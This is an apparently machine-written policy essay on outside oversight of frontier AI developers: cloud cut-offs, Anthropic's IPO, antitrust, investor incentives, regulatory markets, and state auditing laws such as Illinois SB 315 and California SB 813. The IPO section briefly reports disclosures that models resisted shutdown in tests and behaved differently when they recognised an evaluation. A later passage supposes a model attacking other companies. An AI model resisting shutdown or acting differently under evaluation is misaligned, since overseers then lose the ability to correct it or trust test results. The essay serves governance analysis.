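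The US government made a much larger refusal in February 2026, when the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Department of Defense labelled the company a supply-chain risk, as Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports. The dispute arose over limits that Anthropic had placed on military use of its models, so the government was using its buying power against a safeguard. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 144% in the second quarter despite the loss of this very large customer, though it might have grown faster without the dispute.

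### Did the warnings reduce demand for Anthropic's shares?

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also disclosed that models had resisted shutdown in tests and that some behaved differently when they seemed to recognise an evaluation. If investors were inclined to punish companies for such risks, the share sale gave them a good opportunity.

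Investors bought about 980 million Anthropic shares at $83 each, though the company had first planned to sell 825 million at $70 to $78. Orders came to about six times the shares available, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares closed their first day at $97.17. At the time, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index was down more than 11% since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

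The order figures somewhat overstate investors' enthusiasm. The shares on offer were only about 6% of the company, and investors who expect to receive only part of what they request often ask for more than they want. Suppliers, including Google and Nvidia, also bought $26 billion of shares in a private placement, almost a quarter of the $107.3 billion raised. They had commercial reasons to invest that ordinary shareholders didn't have.

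The warnings may still have lowered the price, and this can't be ruled out because nobody can observe what Anthropic would have fetched without them. In early October, investors had discussed a value of about $2 trillion, counting shares that Anthropic had promised but not yet issued. On the same basis, Anthropic was valued at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price and $1.75 trillion at the first-day close. The close was 12.5% below the October figure, a drop not much larger than the Nasdaq's. Anthropic's growth had also slowed. These comparisons are rough, but they suggest that safety risk explains little of the fall.

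Many buyers probably knew about the dangers already. Reuters had reported the prospectus warnings in September, and Amodei had been discussing the risks publicly for years. A warning that investors have already taken into account can't change the price much. Some analysts welcomed the disclosures as a sign that managers understood the risks, though one thought investors might demand a higher return from AI companies in the near term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears*.

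Financial markets are also bad at pricing the risk of extinction. thezvi notes that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. Every other investment would also be worthless, so investors would gain nothing by choosing a different one. Share prices could respond more usefully to smaller dangers, such as lawsuits or the loss of customers after an incident. But Anthropic's sale gives developers little reason to expect that admitting serious risks will make it hard to raise money.

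### Antitrust and contract law

Cloud providers would be more effective if they agreed to refuse a developer together, because it could not then switch to another provider. In the United States, such an agreement could break the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially suspicious when competitors jointly deny a company something it needs to compete, and AI developers need computing power. A developer that won its case could recover three times its losses.

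A safety motive may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the claim that competition itself was unreasonable. A narrow agreement to refuse service to a developer that had failed a published safety test might fare better. Google would still struggle to show that safety was its only motive, since its own Gemini models would benefit if Anthropic lost computing power.

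A supplier acting alone can usually choose its customers, but a refusal to sell can be illegal when it protects a dominant supplier's market power. NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the Justice Department is already asking about Nvidia's investments and sales practices and whether it has pressured customers. The inquiry may end without action, but it gives Nvidia's lawyers a reason to advise against cutting off a developer that competes with companies Nvidia partly owns.

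A unilateral cut-off can also break a contract. If a provider has promised capacity and has no right to suspend it, the developer can sue for its losses. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $184 million a day. If a provider supplied a quarter of Anthropic's computing power and sales fell in proportion, Anthropic would lose about $1.4 billion in sales during a 30-day cut-off. But damages would normally be based on lost profits and the cost of replacement, and many contracts cap them. Any damages the provider owed would add to the right side of the inequality.

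The contract may allow the supplier to leave. InterCapital's *meet the father of claude* describes a computing deal, apparently Anthropic's with SpaceX, that either side can end with 90 days' notice. Giving notice would protect SpaceX from a lawsuit, but 90 days is too long to wait if a model is already attacking other companies. Contracts would be more useful in an emergency if they allowed immediate suspension after specified events, such as an evaluator's finding that a developer had lost control of a model. A law requiring suspension could largely remove both the contract and antitrust problems, because the supplier would be obeying the law rather than acting on a private agreement.

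### Owners also lose in a disaster

Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares, so they would lose a great deal if a disaster ruined the company. Unlike most shareholders, they also have engineers who can understand its systems. A supplier that owns part of its customer might therefore watch it more carefully than one that owns no shares in it.

A developer's investors have the most reason to prevent harm when the developer itself would bear the damage. If thieves copied Anthropic's best model, or an unsafe product drove away its customers, its investors would lose money. But investors also need enough information to notice the problem and some way to change the company's decision. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, although its executives would probably listen to them.

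The argument is much weaker when most of the harm falls on outsiders. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose their investment but don't have to pay the company's remaining debts. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a developer worth $1 trillion can add $20 billion to its value by skipping a safety test. Skipping it creates a 1% chance of a disaster that would destroy the company and do $5 trillion of harm to other people.

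The owners' expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so skipping the test, which gains them $20 billion, leaves them $10 billion better off on average. The expected loss to everyone, including the owners, is 1% of $6 trillion, or $60 billion, which is three times the gain. If the chance of disaster were 3%, the owners would expect to lose $30 billion and would want the test too. Their self-interest protects the public only when their own expected loss is larger than the gain from skipping the test.

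Investors who own shares across the whole economy would bear more of the harm that an AI company causes to others. An index fund that holds Anthropic also holds banks, hospitals and utilities that a disaster could damage. It has a better reason than Anthropic's founders to care about those losses, but it can't easily sell its shares or refuse to buy them. Anthropic could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days, and if it joined, funds that track the index would have to buy its shares whatever they thought of its safety.

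## Laws that require, license or supervise private overseers

Cloud providers, chip suppliers and investors usually lose money if they discipline a frontier developer. A law can create a different kind of overseer by requiring developers to hire an outside auditor and letting the state decide who may do the work. Several American states passed laws in 2026 that do part of this. Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark first published a fuller version of the idea in 2019.

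### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) argues that the usual ways of regulating AI have two deficits. The technical deficit is that legislatures and agencies struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough. Governments therefore leave the details to industry standards, which creates a democratic deficit because companies end up deciding questions of value, such as how much risk the public should accept in exchange for faster innovation.

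Their solution is a market of private regulators, which would work like this:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as how often a bank approves fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for a licence and have to show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. The government requires the companies it wants to regulate to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The regulators compete for their business.
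4. The government audits the private regulators and revokes the licence of any whose clients fall short.

A private regulator could write its own rules, monitor its clients and penalise them, which is more than an auditor would do. Hadfield and Clark also expect private regulators to invent new methods, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions and tests its AI systems. A regulator with a cheaper or more accurate test could win clients from its rivals. It could also hold licences in several countries.

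A private overseer could also win clients by being lenient. The Institute for Law & AI raises this objection to schemes in which developers pick and pay their verifiers, and credit rating agencies have had the same problem. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote one of the state's auditing laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators already admit they are careful because they want developers to let them back in.

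In Hadfield and Clark's model, a lenient private regulator should lose its licence when its clients miss the required outcome. This safeguard works well if failures are common. Suppose two private regulators each oversee banks that handle a million payments a month. If one regulator's banks let through 200 frauds and the other's 100, the government can see the difference within a month.

Catastrophes are too rare for this, so a lenient regulator could win clients for years, just as a lenient insurer could. Suppose two private regulators each oversee four frontier developers for ten years. The strict regulator's clients each have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and the lenient one's clients have a 1% chance. The chance that neither regulator has a catastrophe among its clients in the whole decade is:

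0.995^40 × 0.99^40 ≈ 55%

So after ten years the government would probably have no failure to judge the regulators by. It could use near misses instead, or retest a sample of models itself. But retesting requires technical staff, and a shortage of those staff was one reason for using private regulators. Hadfield and Clark accept that their model won't suit every problem.

### What governments have adopted

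No American government has put the whole model into law. The table compares the main measures, including one bill and one voluntary agreement.

| Measure | Who must be checked | Who picks the checker | Access | Publication | Consequence of a bad finding | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | State can sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | Signed July 2026; audits from January 2028 |
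| California SB 813 | Nobody | The developer, if it wants an audit | Left to contract | Yearly report to the state on the verifier's methods, not its findings | No penalty | Signed September 2026; criteria for verifiers due May 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register | The company under audit | Left to contract | Information about registered auditors | No penalty for the developer; the state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules | Signed September 2026; registration compulsory from January 2029 |
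| Connecticut's pilot | No duty reported | Typically the developer, from up to five approved verifiers | Not reported | Not reported | Probably no certificate, and so less help in court | Enacted spring 2026 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody; it orders a study | Not decided | Not decided | Not decided | Not decided | Enacted 2026; licensing bill possible in early 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | The largest frontier developers | Typically the developer, from licensed verifiers | Not reported | Developers publish information on their models; verifiers report to federal overseers | Few federal powers to act early | Introduced July 2026 |
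| White House Accord | Companies that signed | The company | Not reported | Not reported | The company's own staff fix the problem and a board committee oversees them | Released September 2026; voluntary |

Illinois is the only state that requires frontier developers to be audited. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that California and New York also regulate large developers but don't require an audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor's pay can't depend on the audit's result, and neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The act clearly excludes an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it doesn't define "financial interest", so it might not stop a firm such as Accenture from auditing Anthropic, with which it has a large commercial partnership.

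Auditors in Illinois must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have such standards, but frontier AI safety does not yet have any that most auditors accept, so two honest auditors could test very different things and both claim to have complied.

California will do the opposite and supervise auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire them. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide which auditors qualify as independent verification organizations (IVOs). An applicant must describe its staff's qualifications and the tests it plans to use. Developers can pay an IVO at market rates, but not for a particular result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO over conflicts of interest, poor records or false statements. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls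 the framework voluntary.

Lawmakers changed SB 813 substantially before it became law. The Institute for Law & AI describes an earlier version that would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met a private body's standards. Another version would have created a state commission and had the state develop minimum safety standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the removal of both on 24 August 2026. The final law doesn't protect developers from lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that it was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could cite the audit as evidence that it had been careful, and a victim could reply that the developer ignored the auditor's findings.

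The companion law regulates auditors' conduct. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell an audit of compliance with California law after January 2029 without registering. A registered auditor can't seek or discuss a job with a company while auditing it, a rule that would have applied to the evaluator who was negotiating with Anthropic. An earlier draft also required a 12-month gap between working for a company and auditing it, in either order. The final version replaced that gap with a general ban on relationships that could impair the auditor's independence. This ban will be harder to enforce than a fixed period, but it excludes fewer people from a very small field.

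The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) relayed an estimate that supervision under an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 20 auditors had to cover that through fees, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year, a serious burden for a small non-profit. The registry covers audits of all kinds of AI, so more than 20 auditors will probably share the cost.

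Connecticut and Virginia have not gone as far. Connecticut's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend how to license auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

The federal FRONTIER Act is closest to Hadfield and Clark's model. It would set one public standard, that developers adequately mitigate catastrophic risk, and license competing verifiers to judge whether they meet it. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), the non-profit that promotes this approach, is one of the bill's strongest supporters, but it wanted the government to have more ways to make developers fix problems early, instead of only when a catastrophe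 is imminent.

The bill's duties would vary with the developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill could also displace the state laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that, according to one sponsor's office, it would bring the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois under federal law. In September its main sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November. The Illinois act already lets a developer comply by following designated federal rules if they require audits at least as strict as the state's.

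The White House Accord of 29 September asks companies to monitor risks, set up internal controls and hire outside auditors or evaluators. The Accord doesn't define who may do the assessments or what makes them independent, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a company that sells accredited assessments, so she would benefit from stricter definitions, but she is right about the omission. OpenAI could present its agreements with four assessors as fulfilling the Accord even though it had chosen them itself.

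### What California's experts recommended

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the state to speed up implementation of its auditing laws. The new deadlines are May 2027 for the IVO criteria and December 2027 for most of the work on the registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. Newsom also appointed an expert panel and asked it to consider whether developers should have to host an IVO on site, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

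The panel reported on 18 November. Hadfield was one of its four members, and parts of the report resemble her model. The state would set baseline standards, and developers would need independent testing throughout training and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). California would also license the auditors and could revoke their licences, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports.

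In one departure from the original model, the panel wants California to consider having officials assign auditors to developers. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. Assignment would remove most of the reward for leniency, as it did in the Gujarat trial. It would also weaken the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on to produce better tests, because an auditor with an excellent method couldn't use it to win clients. For frontier AI this trade-off seems worthwhile, because developers already have little reason to prefer the auditor most likely to find a problem.

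Other proposals would give the state itself more power. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency if a company refused to contain a dangerous model, and could limit the use of AI to design new AI. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days and show that they can shut down their models. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees.

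None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Xavier Becerra will succeed Newsom as governor. Becerra has supported only a small part of the package, a public computing service that the panel would fund through a surcharge on auditors' fees.

### Who checks the auditors

After the Enron scandal, a 2002 US law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise auditors. A firm must register with the board before auditing a company listed in the United States. The board is formally a private non-profit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members and approves its budget. Listed companies and brokers fund it through compulsory fees.

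The board inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies and at least every three years if they audit fewer. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff. They check whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion when it signed, but they don't redo the audit.

The board reported serious deficiencies of this kind in 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. For the American arms of the four largest firms, the 2024 figure was 20%. These rates probably overstate the problem, because inspectors deliberately choose many audits that look risky. A deficient audit also doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong. But investors would know much less about auditors' work if the board published nothing.

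The board can fine firms, ban individuals and cancel a firm's registration. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million, its largest penalty, after hundreds of staff had cheated on training exams. KPMG's American firm had earlier hired people from the board and used leaked lists to learn which of its audits inspectors would choose. The SEC fined the American firm $50 million in 2019. An AI supervisor could be compromised in the same way, since its staff and the auditors would come from the same few organisations.

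Inspection seems to change auditors' behaviour. For years some countries, including China, wouldn't let the board inspect their auditors. In a 2016 study, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux found that foreign auditors the board could inspect were more likely than those it couldn't to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in the client's controls. The countries may differ in other ways, but the result fits the Gujarat trial, which included back-checks.

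The board had more than 800 employees in 2024, and private auditing of accounts works as well as it does partly because of them. Stein and colleagues counted fewer than 30 public audit staff for American accounting, but that figure evidently leaves out the board.

An AI version could be much smaller and still review every frontier audit, because there are so few developers. It would need records to review, though, and the Illinois act lets developers restrict auditors from taking notes, copying documents or removing them. These limits protect secrets, but an inspector who arrived a year later might find a signed opinion with almost no evidence to support it. In California, inadequate documentation could count against an IVO. A secure archive at the developer's offices, open to inspectors, would be a reasonable compromise.

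### Boeing's delegated engineers

Boeing chose and paid the employees who approved parts of the 737 MAX on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down if a single sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. During development, Boeing made MCAS more powerful, letting it move part of the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6, and act at low speeds.

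Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know. Those officials didn't learn about the low-speed change in time, so the manuals left out MCAS. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

A House committee reported in 2020 that 39% of the Boeing employees with delegated authority who answered a 2016 company survey had perceived undue pressure. An outside AI auditor has more freedom than a Boeing engineer. But auditors and authorities both depend on the developer to tell them what has changed since the last review, and a frontier model changes much more often than an aircraft.

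The government's decisions contributed to the disaster, even though the FAA had expert staff and the right information. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash followed about three months later. But when the FAA did ground the MAX, the order held for 20 months, and Boeing couldn't escape it by choosing a different regulator. None of the laws in the table gives a state that power over a frontier model.

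### One bad finding in Illinois

Suppose a large developer's safety framework promises a risk assessment before staff extensively use a new model inside the company. In March 2028, staff start using a model without one. The developer must regularly send the state a summary of "any assessment" of the risks from internal use, but it has no assessment to summarise.

An auditor who discovers the breach in October must describe it in the report, explain why it happened and recommend improvements, but can't order the developer to stop using the model. The report goes to the developer, and the act doesn't require the auditor to send a copy to the state. The developer can also bind the auditor to confidentiality, and the act's whistleblower protections cover the developer's employees but not the auditor's.

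The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It can make any redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must give the reason for each as far as those concerns allow. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency receive the same redacted copy. They may request access to the report, but on a plain reading the developer can redact that version too. The act also mentions unredacted reports in the state's possession, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps by subpoena.

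Only the Attorney General can sue under the act. The fine for a first violation, even skipping an audit altogether, is at most $1 million, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more, so a developer that refuses one for the first time might save more than it pays in fines.

Publication of the report could hurt the developer more than the fine. Customers might ask questions, an insurer might raise its premiums, and a person whom the model later harmed could cite the report in an ordinary negligence case. The developer's cloud provider would also have the evidence it lacked, although a provider that owns part of the developer would still have little reason to act on it.

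The developer could respond by assessing the model properly. It could also rewrite its framework to commit to less, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. The act requires the developer to describe in its framework how it assesses risks from internal use, but doesn't set a minimum standard for those assessments. The developer could therefore pay a small fine, weaken its commitments and keep running the same model.

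To change that outcome, legislators would have to give the state more authority. Illinois could require auditors to send serious findings directly to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to suspend use of the model until the developer had assessed it. The state could also set a minimum standard for the assessment, so that a developer couldn't weaken it by rewriting its own rules. And it could tie fines to revenue, as the EU does. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate.
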